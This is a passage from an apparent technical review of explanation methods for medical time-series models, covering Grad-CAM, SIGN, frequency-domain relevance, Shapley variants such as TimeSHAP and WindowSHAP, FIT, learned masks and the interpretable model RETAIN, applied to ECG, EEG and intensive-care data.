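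### Why Grad-CAM is coarse in time

Grad-CAM works with the output of a late convolutional layer. That output consists of several curves, each showing where along the recording one learned filter responded. The method weights each curve $A_k$ by its average gradient, adds the weighted curves together and sets negative values to zero:

$$L_t = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A_{k,t}\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{T'}\sum_t \frac{\partial S}{\partial A_{k,t}}$$

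Here $T'$ is the number of time positions left in that layer, which is usually far smaller than the number of samples in the recording. The network of Arends and colleagues halves the length of the signal every two layers. After five halvings, one position stands for 32 samples, or 64 milliseconds at 500 samples a second, which is about the length of a P wave. After six, it stands for 128 milliseconds, which is longer than a typical ST segment. Each position also depends on samples outside its own interval, because every layer's filters combine neighbouring positions. Software then stretches the short curve to the length of the ECG by filling in values between positions. The resulting heatmap looks smooth but contains no finer detail than the short curve.

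An earlier layer would give finer timing, but its filters respond to simpler shapes, such as a rising slope that occurs in many parts of the heartbeat. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) explains that researchers usually use the last convolutional layer because they expect it to offer the best compromise between detecting meaningful patterns and locating them precisely.

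In a typical one-dimensional network, Grad-CAM also can't separate the leads, because the first layer adds the filtered leads together. The map can highlight the ST segment without showing whether the front or the lower wall of the heart was responsible, a distinction that cardiologists make by comparing leads.

Guided Grad-CAM restores both kinds of detail by multiplying the coarse map by a sample-level map from guided backpropagation, which modifies the gradient by discarding negative gradient values during the backward pass. Shrikumar and colleagues object that discarding them can hide inputs that count against the diagnosis. For example, a clear P wave is evidence against atrial fibrillation, but the map may not highlight it.

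### Tall waves and the SIGN correction

Several of these formulas multiply by the height of the signal, which matters a lot on an ECG. Suppose a toy linear model has two inputs. The R peak is 1.0 mV high and has a gradient of 0.1, while the ST segment is raised by 0.05 mV and has a gradient of 1.0. The R peak adds 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.10 to the model's score and the ST segment adds 1.0 × 0.05 = 0.05, for a total of 0.15. The model is ten times as sensitive to the ST segment as to the R peak.

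| Method, with a zero baseline where it needs one | R peak | ST segment |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient or SmoothGrad | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or basic LRP | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Gradient times the sign of the input (SIGN) | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The R peak is 20 times as tall as the ST segment, but the ST segment's gradient is only ten times as large, so the R peak gets twice the score. The same arithmetic applies at every sample of a real trace. Unless the gradients are very uneven, a map that includes the signal's height as a factor will resemble the trace itself. The 12-method comparison by Arends and colleagues is consistent with this, as gradient times input gave maps more like those of the baseline methods than like the plain gradient.

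The figure of 0.10 is correct, because flattening the R peak would lower this score by 0.10, while flattening the ST segment would lower it by only 0.05. But healthy people have R peaks too, so most of that 0.10 would be present without disease. If the baseline were a healthy heartbeat with an R peak of 0.9 mV and a level ST segment, Integrated Gradients would give the R peak 0.01 and the ST segment 0.05. Tall waves therefore get larger attributions partly because the patient is being compared with a flat line.

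Gradient times input also depends on how the researchers prepare the data. Some rescale each recording so that its lowest point is 0 and its highest is 1. In a trace that runs from −0.5 to 1.0 mV, the electrically quiet stretches become 0.33, and the bottom of a deep S wave (the dip after the R peak) becomes 0. The method then gives credit to the quiet stretches but not to the bottom of the S wave.

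Gumpfer, Prim and colleagues (2023), in *SIGNed explanations*, replaced the input in the product by its sign, which is +1 or −1:

$$\text{sign}(x_{c,t})\,G_{c,t}$$

This removes the effect of height and reverses the order in the toy example, giving 0.1 for the R peak and 1.0 for the ST segment. The sign is still useful when a network responds to ST depression. For example, the segment might be at −0.05 mV with a gradient of −1.0. The gradient is negative because a higher voltage would lower the score, but a reader could mistake that for evidence against the disease. Multiplying by the sign of the voltage gives +1.0, which correctly marks the depression as evidence for the disease.

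One drawback of SIGN is that its two scores add up to 1.1 although the model's score is 0.15, so they are no longer shares of the prediction. The method is also unstable near the flat line. If a slow drift in the recording moves the ST segment from 0.01 to −0.01 mV, its SIGN score flips from +1.0 to −1.0 while the network's output hardly changes. Filtering out slow drift beforehand should help, and Gumpfer and colleagues did so in their 2026 comparison of 13 methods.

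The correction was first proposed for images. The 2026 comparison, which shares several authors with the original proposal, tested it on four ECG classifiers trained on PTB-XL. It assessed only plausibility, so it does not show whether SIGN maps are also more faithful.

### Combining maps from aligned heartbeats

A tendency to mark tall waves is hard to establish from one heatmap, so Gumpfer and colleagues combined maps from many recordings. They located the R peaks, took two complete heartbeats from each recording and resampled every beat to 500 steps. They then kept the positive attributions, rescaled each map to a maximum of 1 and dropped values below 0.05. They drew a histogram of the remaining values at each step instead of averaging them. The histograms also show how much the attributions vary between beats.

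Alignment corrects for heartbeats starting at different times, but resampling each beat to 500 steps distorts durations. At 60 beats a minute, the 500 steps cover one second, and a normal PR interval of 160 milliseconds takes up 80 of them. At 100 beats a minute, the same interval takes up 133 steps, which would represent 267 milliseconds at the slower rate. A combined map can show that a network uses the region between the P wave and the QRS complex, but it doesn't reliably show whether the network measures how long that region lasts. It also can't show whether the network relies on the spacing between beats. Gumpfer and colleagues included only correctly detected cases of each disease, so the maps don't show what the networks respond to when they produce false positives.

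### A resting heartbeat as the baseline

In their study of activity recognition, Getnet and colleagues replaced the flat-line baseline with a shifted resting ECG. Their version of Integrated Gradients multiplies the averaged gradient by $x_{c,t} - b_{c,t+s}$, where $b$ is the resting trace and $s$ is the chosen shift. A tall R peak therefore receives attribution only to the extent that it differs from the same person's R peak at rest.

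Getnet and colleagues' finding that the P and T waves received the most attribution depends largely on a rough division of the heartbeat. They divided the time between successive R peaks into four equal parts, added up the attributions in each, and treated the second and third parts as the T and P waves. This labelling is least reliable for the most strenuous activities. At 60 beats a minute, the second part runs from 250 to 500 milliseconds after the R peak, where the T wave usually lies. At 180 beats a minute, it runs from 83 to 167 milliseconds, which may include much of the ST segment. They chose equal parts because movement makes the real boundaries hard to find, and they describe the match as approximate.

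They also devised a score for pairs of leads, which is high when the lead that departs further from rest also has the larger gradients. Lead I, recorded across the chest, consistently scored high. They attribute this to chest muscles, which disturb the lead during movement, and suggest that the network was able to use the disturbance. This explanation is in tension with the conclusion about P and T waves. If the network can tell running from sitting by muscle noise, some of the relevance assigned to those waves may be due to noise that occurs at the same time. The evidence consists of heatmaps and totals per segment, which cannot separate the waves from the noise. Removing the muscle noise and checking whether the network still recognised the activities would be a more direct test.

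### Moving relevance into the frequency domain

A network that reads voltages over time has no frequency inputs for an attribution method to score. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) adds a "virtual inspection layer" in front of the network. The recording is first converted to frequencies, and the layer converts them back to the original signal. The network receives the same input as before, so it needs no retraining, and the attribution method can now score the frequencies.

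Their main version, DFT-LRP, combines LRP with the discrete Fourier transform, which writes a signal as a sum of regular waves. Let $x_n$ be the signal at sample $n$, $R_n$ the relevance of that sample, and $x_n^{(k)}$ the part of the signal that comes from wave $k$. The relevance of the wave is then

$$R_k = \sum_n \frac{x_n^{(k)}}{x_n}\,R_n$$

For example, suppose a sample of 0.5 is the sum of 0.8 from a slow wave and −0.3 from a fast one, and has a relevance of 0.10. The slow wave receives 0.16 and the fast one −0.06. Summing over the whole recording gives each frequency's relevance without changing the total. A short-time version does this within successive windows to show when each frequency mattered.

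Vielhaben and colleagues first tested the method on artificial signals. A small network identified which of four frequencies were present, with at least 99.7% accuracy. DFT-LRP placed 94% of the positive relevance on the correct frequencies when there was little noise and 80% when there was more. The plain gradient placed 51% and 46% there. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input scored exactly the same as LRP, as expected because the network was nearly linear. With windows a tenth as long as the signal, the short-time version placed 36% there on the low-noise task, because short windows blur neighbouring frequencies.

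In a second test, they added noise only to recordings of the spoken digit "zero". The trained network classified 98% of noisy recordings as zero, whatever the speaker had said. In the example they show, the time map had only a faint sign of this reliance on noise, in the silence before and after the word, while the frequency map concentrated relevance below 50 Hz, where the noise was. Frequency maps are easier for a person to read, but they were not more faithful overall. On an ordinary digit classifier, deleting the top-ranked inputs had about the same effect for LRP in either domain, and restoring them to an empty signal worked better in the time domain.

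Vielhaben and colleagues' ECG example used single heartbeats from the MIT-BIH arrhythmia database, which has recordings of 47 people. A convolutional network sorted the beats into five categories with 95.3% accuracy. For one normal beat, the map over time highlighted the QRS complex, which is clinically plausible. But the frequency map gave much of the relevance to frequency zero, the average voltage of the whole beat. Frequency zero had the highest relevance in 44.3% of the test beats. They conclude that for these beats the network relied on a shortcut with no basis in cardiology.

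The amplitude problem makes that conclusion less certain. DFT-LRP multiplies each wave by its own size, so a large average receives high relevance for the same reason that a tall R peak does. The researchers also padded the beats to a common length of 1.5 seconds, so the average may depend on how much padding a beat contains, and therefore on the beat's duration, which does have medical meaning. Subtracting the average from each beat and running the network again would show how much the average matters. DFT-LRP also handles each lead separately, so it cannot reveal when a network depends on a relation between leads.

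Kechris and colleagues carried Integrated Gradients into other domains in the same way. If $z$ is the converted recording and $T^{-1}$ the conversion back to a signal, the formula for real-valued components is

$$IG_k = (z_k - z'_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(T^{-1}(z' + \alpha(z-z')))}{\partial z_k}\,d\alpha$$

A similar formula covers Fourier components, which are complex numbers. One test used a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist pulse sensor. When the estimate was off by less than one beat a minute, the map highlighted the true heart rate and twice that rate, a normal overtone of the pulse. In a recording where the estimate was off by nearly 27 beats a minute, the map highlighted frequencies unrelated to the heart. A developer could use such a map to notice that the network had followed the wearer's movements.

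Deleting the top 3% of frequencies changed the estimated heart rate by an average of 66 beats a minute, compared with 10 for the top 3% of time points. The comparison is uneven because a steady pulse occupies only a few frequencies, so deleting them can erase it from the whole recording, while deleting 3% of the time points leaves most of every heartbeat in place. A better control would have been to delete the 3% of frequencies that were strongest in the recording, chosen without using the network.

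The EEG test had a fairer comparison. Kechris and colleagues studied a transformer that detects epileptic seizures, using 19-channel signals separated into statistically independent components. In one recording, the highest attribution went to the component with most of the seizure activity, a repeating spike-and-wave pattern at about 4.5 Hz, and the components with muscle noise received none. Keeping only the top-ranked component changed the predicted seizure probability by 0.07 on average, while keeping only a random one changed it by 0.44. Deleting the top component changed the probability by 0.18, while deleting a random one changed it by less than 0.01. The top component was therefore nearly sufficient for the prediction but not necessary, perhaps because some seizure activity remained in other components, as it did in the second component of the recording they show.

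These maps depend on how well the components are separated. If a component mixes seizure activity with muscle noise, a high score cannot show which one the network used. Kechris and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen domain can still produce a clean-looking map.

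## Perturbation, masking and Shapley methods for sequences

Perturbation methods change part of a record and score that part by how much the model's output changes. Unlike gradient and relevance methods, most of them can explain a model that a hospital can query but whose internals it cannot inspect. Each change requires another run of the model, so much of the methods' design serves to reduce the number of runs.

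### From single samples to segments

Occlusion replaces one stretch of a signal with a fixed value. *Occlusion-Based Explanations in Deep Recurrent Models for Biomedical Signals* (Resta, Monreale and Bacciu, 2021) applies it to networks trained for three tasks: estimating the arterial blood pressure curve from an ECG and a fingertip pulse sensor, estimating chest vibrations from an ECG and a breathing signal, and classifying single heartbeats as healthy or diseased.

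Two networks with similar accuracy differed in which signal they relied on more. Hiding the whole ECG raised one recurrent network's average error in blood pressure from 17.6 to 19.0, and hiding the pulse signal raised it to 20.0. The second network, which had convolutional layers before the recurrent ones, relied more on the ECG. Its error rose from 17.8 to 19.6 without the ECG and to 18.7 without the pulse signal. Hiding 0.2 seconds of ECG changed the first network's output by 0.62 on average, and hiding a full second changed it by 1.43. But a one-second window usually covers a whole heartbeat, so it can't show which wave caused the change.

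Most of the evidence consists of heatmaps and changes in error. As a check, Resta and colleagues compared occlusion with Integrated Gradients on one heartbeat classifier. The two methods chose the same or neighbouring windows as the most important in 68.2% of cases. How good that is depends on the agreement expected by chance, which varies with window length. If a 187-sample heartbeat is divided into eight windows of about 25 samples, two windows picked at random would be the same or neighbouring 34% of the time. With four windows of about 50 samples, this would happen 62.5% of the time.

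Occlusion also misses evidence that is repeated elsewhere in the signal. LIME instead switches off many parts at random, records the model's output for each pattern and fits a linear model to the results. Each part's coefficient is its importance score. Single samples work poorly as parts because a ten-second, twelve-lead ECG has 60,000 of them, and an ordinary linear fit needs at least as many model runs as coefficients. Removing samples at random also leaves a trace full of spikes. Cutting each lead into 0.2-second segments gives 600 parts, each long enough to contain a wave.

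LIMESegment, a version of LIME for time series, switches such segments on and off. In *timeXplain*, Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues (2020) let the user choose between stretches of time, frequency bands and summary statistics, and they used the method to compare general-purpose classifiers. Neves (2021) adapted several model-agnostic methods to single heartbeats and added the signal's rate of change to the explanation, so that a prediction could be attributed to the signal's slope as well as its height.

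### Shapley values and their cost

Shapley values treat the inputs as players who share a payment, the model's output. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the inputs in the set $S$ keep their values and the method replaces the others. With $m$ inputs, the share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all inputs. The bracket is the difference that input $i$ makes when it joins $S$, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. For the alarm that either of two fast heart-rate readings can set off, a reading adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so each gets one half. The shares always add up to the difference between the output for the full record and the output with everything replaced.

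An exact calculation needs the output for every possible set, which means $2^m$ runs. The intensive-care records that Yeo and colleagues studied cover 48 hours and 135 variables. With one value an hour, they have 6,480 cells. Merging the hours into four-hour windows reduces this to 1,620, but $2^{1620}$ runs are still impossible. KernelSHAP therefore tries a random selection of sets and fits a linear model, as LIME does, but weights each set $z$ by

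$$\pi(z) = \frac{m-1}{\binom{m}{|z|}\,|z|\,(m-|z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of inputs kept. These weights make the coefficients approach the Shapley values as the number of sets grows. The fit still needs at least as many runs as there are inputs, so four-hour windows cut that minimum to a quarter.

*Interpretable manifold learning for T-wave alternans assessment*, a study of small beat-to-beat changes in the T wave, adds the objection that the usual way of calculating Shapley values disrupts the signal's coherence in time, because it keeps some samples and replaces their neighbours. Windows reduce this problem too.

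Grouping readings changes how the method divides the credit. Suppose an alarm requires a fast heart rate at noon, a fast heart rate at one o'clock and a high lactate. If the method scores the three readings separately, each gets a third of the credit. If a window merges the two heart-rate readings, the window and the lactate each get half, so the lactate's share grows although the patient and the model are the same.

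Many clinical studies avoid this choice by scoring single time points and grouping the scores afterwards, which makes the explanation easier to read but doesn't reduce the number of model runs. *SHAP value-based ERP analysis (SHERPA)*, an EEG study, computed 768 explanations, one per time point, and then cut 40-millisecond windows around the peaks. *Explainable deep-learning models to predict diaphragmatic dysfunction and cognitive stress*, which covers patients on ventilators, added up SHAP values in sliding windows and drew them as heatmaps. *Explainable deep learning for early sepsis detection from ICU time-series data* left the scores ungrouped and ranked each variable at each time step in a summary plot.

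### TimeSHAP and WindowSHAP

A recurrent network carries a memory from step to step, but KernelSHAP in its original form changes only the latest input. An early explanation of deaths in intensive care kept the memory fixed, so earlier events could receive no credit. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) instead applies changes across the whole sequence. It scores an event by replacing all the variables at one time step with their training averages, and a feature by replacing one variable at every time step.

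To save model runs, the method first groups old events. It splits the sequence into an older and a more recent block, calculates the exact Shapley values of the two blocks from four model runs, and moves the split back in time until the older block's score falls below a threshold. The events in the older block then share a single score. At the threshold Bento and colleagues chose, the median history shrank from about 139 events to 14, and the share of histories short enough for an exact calculation rose from 10% to 58%. Over ten repetitions, the standard deviation of the scores fell from 1.71 to 0.98 times their mean, which is still a large spread.

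Scoring single cells requires more grouping. TimeSHAP selects the events and features whose scores exceed a second threshold, and individually scores only the cells where a selected event and a selected feature cross. The other cells of each selected event form one group, as do the other cells of each selected feature, and everything else goes into two large groups. In an example with 60 events and 10 features, two events and three features pass the threshold, which leaves 13 scores instead of 600.

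Bento and colleagues tested TimeSHAP on bank fraud and used no patient data. The explanations matched what fraud analysts look for, such as a change of account settings followed by a login and a transfer. High scores for the client's age also pointed to a bias, which a later audit confirmed when it found more false alarms for older clients. This is useful evidence, but Bento and colleagues did not test the explanations by planting a signal or deleting the top-ranked inputs.

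TimeSHAP groups older events when their total contribution is close to zero, which can hide important parts of a medical history. For example, if an old transplant raises a patient's predicted risk by 0.2 and years of stable blood tests lower it by 0.2, the two cancel out and neither appears in the explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) adapted TimeSHAP to intensive-care patients at risk of drug-resistant infection. The adapted method, IT-SHAP, explains the prediction at every time step from the data available up to then, which suits a risk score that staff follow through the day.

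*WindowSHAP* (Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues, 2022) keeps the variables separate and merges only neighbouring time steps. It has three versions. The simplest uses fixed windows of equal length. The sliding version uses overlapping windows, so the result depends less on where a boundary falls. The dynamic version uses narrow windows where the scores are high and wide ones elsewhere. For records of 120 hourly steps, merging ten neighbouring steps cut the computing time by 80% compared with KernelSHAP. Nayebi and colleagues tested the method on patients with traumatic brain injury and on general intensive-care records, and measured how changing the top-ranked parts affected the predictions. Like TimeSHAP, the dynamic version can miss opposing effects, because it doesn't divide a wide window if the effects inside it cancel out.

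The table shows what each kind of grouping would do to the 48-hour record with 135 variables.

| What receives one score | Number of scores | What the scores cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| One variable in one hour | 6,480 | Nothing |
| One variable in a four-hour window | 1,620 | The hours within a window |
| One variable over the whole stay (TimeSHAP, by feature) | 135 | The hours |
| All variables in one hour (TimeSHAP, by event) | 48 | The variables |
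| TimeSHAP by cell, if 5 hours and 8 variables pass the threshold | 55 | Cells outside the 40 crossings, except as groups |

Choosing segment boundaries with a specialised algorithm may add little. Papadeas and colleagues compared eight ways of dividing a series into segments and found that the number of segments mattered more than the method used to choose them. Equal-length segments did better than most of the specialised algorithms. In *TSHAP*, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2025) also use simple sliding windows, and they keep the number of groups small enough to calculate exact Shapley values for each.

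### Scoring what a new reading changed

An intensive-care model may update its prediction every hour, and a doctor may want to know why the risk has just risen. FIT, which Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when*, introduced, scores a new observation by how much of the latest change in the prediction it explains. It compares probability distributions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart:

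$$I(x_{S,t}) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|X_{0:t})\,\|\,p(y|X_{0:t-1})\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|X_{0:t})\,\|\,p(y|X_{0:t-1},x_{S,t})\big)$$

Here $X_{0:t}$ is the record up to time $t$, and $x_{S,t}$ is the new values of one or more variables. The first term measures how much the prediction changed when all the new readings arrived. The second measures how much of that change remains unexplained if only $x_{S,t}$ arrives. To calculate the second term, FIT trains a generator to fill in plausible values for the other new readings, then averages the model's predictions over many sets of these values.

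For example, suppose the predicted risk of death rises from 10% to 50%. The first term is 0.51. If the new lactate reading alone would have raised the risk to 40%, the second term is 0.02 and lactate gets a score of 0.49. If the new blood pressure reading alone would have raised it to 12%, the second term is 0.43 and blood pressure gets a score of 0.08. If a patient's risk stays at 80% all day, no reading gets a positive score, because there is no change to explain. The score also doesn't show the direction of the change, so a reading that lowered the risk can score as high as one that raised it.

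Tonekaboni and colleagues first tested the methods on data with planted signals. In the easiest test, the correct label changes when the first spike appears in one of three signals. They scored each method by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if the method ranks every planted point above all the others. FIT scored 0.87, occlusion with replacement values drawn from the same variable scored 0.93, and LIME, applied separately at each time step, scored 0.01.

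FIT had a clear lead in a harder test, scoring 0.17 while the other methods scored at most 0.04. In that test, a hidden state determined which signal the label depended on, and the answer key marked only the moments when the state changed. But the label depended on that signal's current value at every step, so a method that marked the signal throughout lost points even though it was probably describing the network correctly. The test favors methods that explain changes, which is what FIT was designed to do.

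The clinical test used MIMIC-III, a public collection of records from about 40,000 intensive-care patients in Boston. One network used vital signs, laboratory results and basic facts about the patient to predict death within 48 hours. Tonekaboni and colleagues replaced the top-ranked readings with the previous values and measured the fall in the area under the ROC curve, which shows how well a model ranks patients who die above those who survive. Replacing the top 5% of readings lowered the area by 0.046 with FIT's ranking and by 0.045 with DeepLIFT's. Replacing the top 50 readings per patient gave FIT a larger lead, 0.133 against 0.095 for the next-best method, but only among patients whose risk had changed sharply. In the same test on a second network, which predicted the use of ventilation and of drugs to raise blood pressure, the fall was 0.050 for FIT and 0.072 for a gradient-based version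 of SHAP.

FIT gives credit only for an observation's immediate effect. A high lactate at noon may have little effect until a fall in blood pressure at two o'clock makes it alarming. WinIT, from *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Predictions* (2021), adds up an observation's effects on the predictions in a window of $N$ time steps:

$$I(S,a) = \sum_{b=a}^{a+N-1} I(S,a,b)$$

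where $I(S,a,b)$ is the importance of the observation at time $a$ for the prediction at time $b$. To isolate it, the method removes the variable from $a$ to $b$, then only from the next step to $b$, and takes the difference. If removing the lactate readings from noon to two o'clock changes the two o'clock prediction by 0.30, and removing only the later ones changes it by 0.10, the noon reading gets 0.20. The paper tested WinIT on planted signals, including some with delayed effects, and with deletion on MIMIC-III.

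Both methods depend on a generator that requires a value for every variable at every step. Yeo and colleagues tried several ways to adapt the generator to sparse hospital records, but got the best results by dropping it and deleting events instead. This removes the part of FIT that was meant to keep the altered records realistic.

### Learned masks

The methods so far choose what to change in advance or at random. A learned mask makes the choice by optimisation. It gives every cell a number $m_{t,i}$ between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the value of variable $i$ at time $t$ and 0 replaces it. Dynamask, from *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (2021), looks for a small, smooth mask that leaves the prediction nearly the same. In simplified form, its objective is

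$$\min_M\; D\big(f(\tilde{X}_M), f(X)\big) + \lambda_1 \sum_{t,i} m_{t,i} + \lambda_2 \sum_{t,i} |m_{t+1,i} - m_{t,i}|$$

where $\tilde{X}_M$ is the partly replaced record and $D$ measures the change in the prediction. The second term penalises large masks, and the third penalises jumps from one time step to the next. A mask that keeps hours 4 to 6 of a six-hour record has one jump, while a mask that keeps hours 2, 4 and 6 has five, so the objective favours unbroken stretches. Finding the mask normally takes gradients through the model, so Dynamask needs more access than occlusion does.

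Masks and Shapley values measure different things. In the alarm example, keeping either fast reading is enough to preserve the output, so the smallest mask keeps one and drops the other. The readings then score 1 and 0, whereas their Shapley values are one half each.

Dynamask replaces values with an average of nearby ones. *Multimodal Interpretable Data-Driven Models for Early Prediction of Antimicrobial Multidrug Resistance* (2024) used a moving average of earlier values, which makes the replacement easy to understand. But such an average can hide a sustained abnormality, as the nearest observed value can.

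Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, therefore trains a second network, along with the mask, to produce the replacements. This method, ExtremalMask, can base each replacement on the whole record rather than a few neighbouring values. The second network could restore the evidence that the mask removed, so the objective also penalises large replacement values. *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (2024) also trains the replacements to resemble records from a different class.

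The original papers on Dynamask and ExtremalMask tested the methods with planted signals and with deletion tests on MIMIC-III. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) applied the two methods to predictions of organ failure and illustrated the results for two patients. The scores varied less over time than those of other methods and rose towards the onset of organ failure. The smoothness is weak evidence for Dynamask, because its objective penalises jumps in the mask from one time step to the next. A single abnormal laboratory result surrounded by normal ones would incur this penalty twice, so it may disappear from the mask even if the model relied on it.

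*Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) describes learned masks as more successful for time series than adaptations of LIME and SHAP, and extends them to combinations of time and frequency. In Yeo and colleagues' deletion tests on sparse intensive-care charts, however, the learned-mask method Dynamask and the SHAP adaptation TimeSHAP both scored only slightly above a random ranking.

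### Explainers that learn from many records

Dynamask has to find a new mask for every patient. TimeX instead trains a separate, interpretable model, called a surrogate, to imitate the original network's behaviour. Once trained, it can produce a mask for a new record in a single pass. However, the mask describes the original network only as far as the surrogate imitates it accurately.

TimeX++ also trains a network to produce masks. In the 2026 version described in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, the network assigns each cell a probability $\pi_{t,d}$ of being kept, and a random draw converts these probabilities into a mask of zeros and ones. A generator then turns the masked record into one that resembles real data. Training favors generated records that the original classifier gives the same label as the unmasked record. Another term in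 the training objective, as in Dynamask, discourages masks that switch on and off from step to step.

The paper also describes a penalty that is meant to keep the masks sparse:

$$\sum_{t,d}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{t,d}\,\|\,r\big)$$

This is the same KL divergence that FIT uses. Here it measures how far each cell's probability of being kept, $\pi_{t,d}$, is from a fixed target probability, $r$. For attribution maps, the default value of $r$ is 0.5. The penalty is then zero when every cell has an even chance of being kept, and it is the same for a cell certain to be kept as for one certain to be dropped. It therefore discourages keep probabilities near 0 or 1, but does not by itself favour small masks. For counterfactuals, the default is 0.1, which does favour small masks.

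### Recurring shapes and their context

*SHAPEX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also uses Shapley values, but it learns from the data which segments to use. It first learns a small dictionary of short shapes that help to tell the classes apart. For a new recording, it slides each shape along the signal and marks the segments that match well. These segments are the players in the Shapley formula. To remove one, ShapeX replaces it with a straight line between its two ends, which avoids sudden edges. It considers only sets of connected segments, which keeps the number of model runs low.

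Huang and colleagues tested ShapeX on signals with planted patterns, on ECGs with labelled QRS complexes and, using deletion, on 112 general datasets. Several methods scored lower when the planted pattern was the same height as the rest of the signal than when it was taller. In one pair of tests, TimeX++ fell from 0.64 to 0.37, while ShapeX fell less, from 0.81 to 0.64. Huang and colleagues conclude that TimeX and TimeX++ tend to mark unusual values rather than the pattern itself.

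On the ECGs, ShapeX scored 0.72, compared with 0.66 for TimeX++, 0.47 for TimeX, 0.42 for Integrated Gradients, 0.33 for Dynamask and 0.30 for WinIT. The scores measure how well each method finds the QRS complex, so they measure faithfulness only if the classifier relied on that complex.

In the same paper, Huang and colleagues tried using the shape matches as the map, without the Shapley step. The score fell only to 0.70, still above TimeX++'s, although a separate measure of how much of the labelled region the map covered fell from 0.70 to 0.38. The dictionary of shapes is learned from the dataset's labels, so producing this map doesn't involve the classifier. A method can therefore do well on this test without using the model it is meant to explain.

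In deletion tests on two datasets, Huang and colleagues found that equal-length segments did worse than learned shapes. This conflicts with the broader comparison by Papadeas and colleagues, although that study did not include ShapeX. ShapeX handles only one channel, and Huang and colleagues leave multichannel and irregular records to future work, so ShapeX can't yet explain models of twelve-lead ECGs or intensive-care charts.

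The same shape may also mean different things in different recordings. A rapid run of heartbeats is normal during exercise and worrying at rest. Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues (2026), in *CoLaX*, add a summary of the whole sequence to the approach of ShapeX. If $A_{t,k}$ is how well shape $k$ matches at time $t$, CoLaX adjusts it to

$$A^{\text{ctx}}_{t,k} = w_k\,A_{t,k}\,(1+\alpha c_t)$$

where $w_k$ depends on the whole recording, $c_t$ on the context around time $t$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of that local effect. Stretches above a threshold become segments, and the classifier's outputs then determine their Shapley values. On planted patterns whose relevance depended on context, CoLaX scored 30% higher on average than the best competing method. It also had the highest score on labelled ECGs, and Zhang and colleagues used deletion tests for general datasets without labels.

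The context affects which segments CoLaX tests. If the adjustment pushes a segment below the threshold, CoLaX never removes that segment and gives it a score of zero, even if the classifier depends on it. The final map uses absolute values, so it can't show whether a segment raised or lowered the probability of a diagnosis. With only one score per time point, it also can't show which ECG lead the evidence came from.

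## Attention, prototypes and other models built to be interpretable

Ante-hoc models need none of the separate methods described so far, because their own structure supplies the explanation.

### Rudin's argument and the main objection to it

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2018 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box ones. As Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) summarise her distinction in *Attention is not not Explanation*, an explanation is a plausible but not necessarily faithful reconstruction of how a model reached its decision. Interpretability is harder to achieve because people must understand how inputs relate to outputs overall, as they can from the coefficients of a linear regression. Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022), with Rudin as a senior author, add in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury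 Continuum* that post-hoc methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. They write that an interpretable model's explanation has "perfect fidelity" because it is the calculation itself. Arends and colleagues found that 12 attribution methods had limited reliability on ECGs, and they also suggest inherently interpretable models as an alternative.

The best objection is that a readable final step may rest on learned features that nobody can read. Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith (2025), in *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution*, provide a clear example. They predict deaths in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. A recurrent network scores the vital signs, a transformer scores the clinical notes, and a logistic regression combines the two scores:

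$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + w_{\text{vitals}}\,z_{\text{vitals}} + w_{\text{notes}}\,z_{\text{notes}}$$

The combined model's score is the sum of a vitals term and a notes term, each from its own network. If the vitals term is 0.3 and the notes term 0.9 for some patient, the notes added exactly three times as much to the score as the vital signs did. The sum doesn't show what in the notes raised the score, so Bakumenko and colleagues use Integrated Gradients inside each network, with an all-zero baseline for the vital signs. The combined model had an area under the ROC curve (AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.891, compared with 0.876 for the better single network. Making the final step readable therefore didn't reduce accuracy, but the two networks that feed it are still opaque.

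This objection applies to deep models with an interpretable part, but not to a linear regression on measured variables. These deep models differ in how much of the calculation happens before the part a person can read.

### RETAIN

*Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (2021) calls RETAIN the best-known attention model for patient records. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) designed it for series of visits, each with a set of diagnosis, medication and procedure codes. An ordinary recurrent network with attention mixes each visit with earlier ones before applying the attention weights, so a high weight on a visit in March may reflect something from January. RETAIN keeps the visits separate and uses recurrent networks only to set the weights.

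Each code $k$ has a learned vector $e_k$, and the vector $v_j$ of visit $j$ is the sum of its codes' vectors. One recurrent network goes through the visits from the latest to the earliest and gives each a weight $\alpha_j$. These weights are positive and add up to 1. A second network, also running backwards, gives each visit a vector $\beta_j$ of values between −1 and 1, which can weaken or reverse each component of $v_j$. For a single disease, the predicted probability is

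$$p = \sigma\Big(w \cdot \sum_j \alpha_j\,(\beta_j \odot v_j) + b\Big)$$

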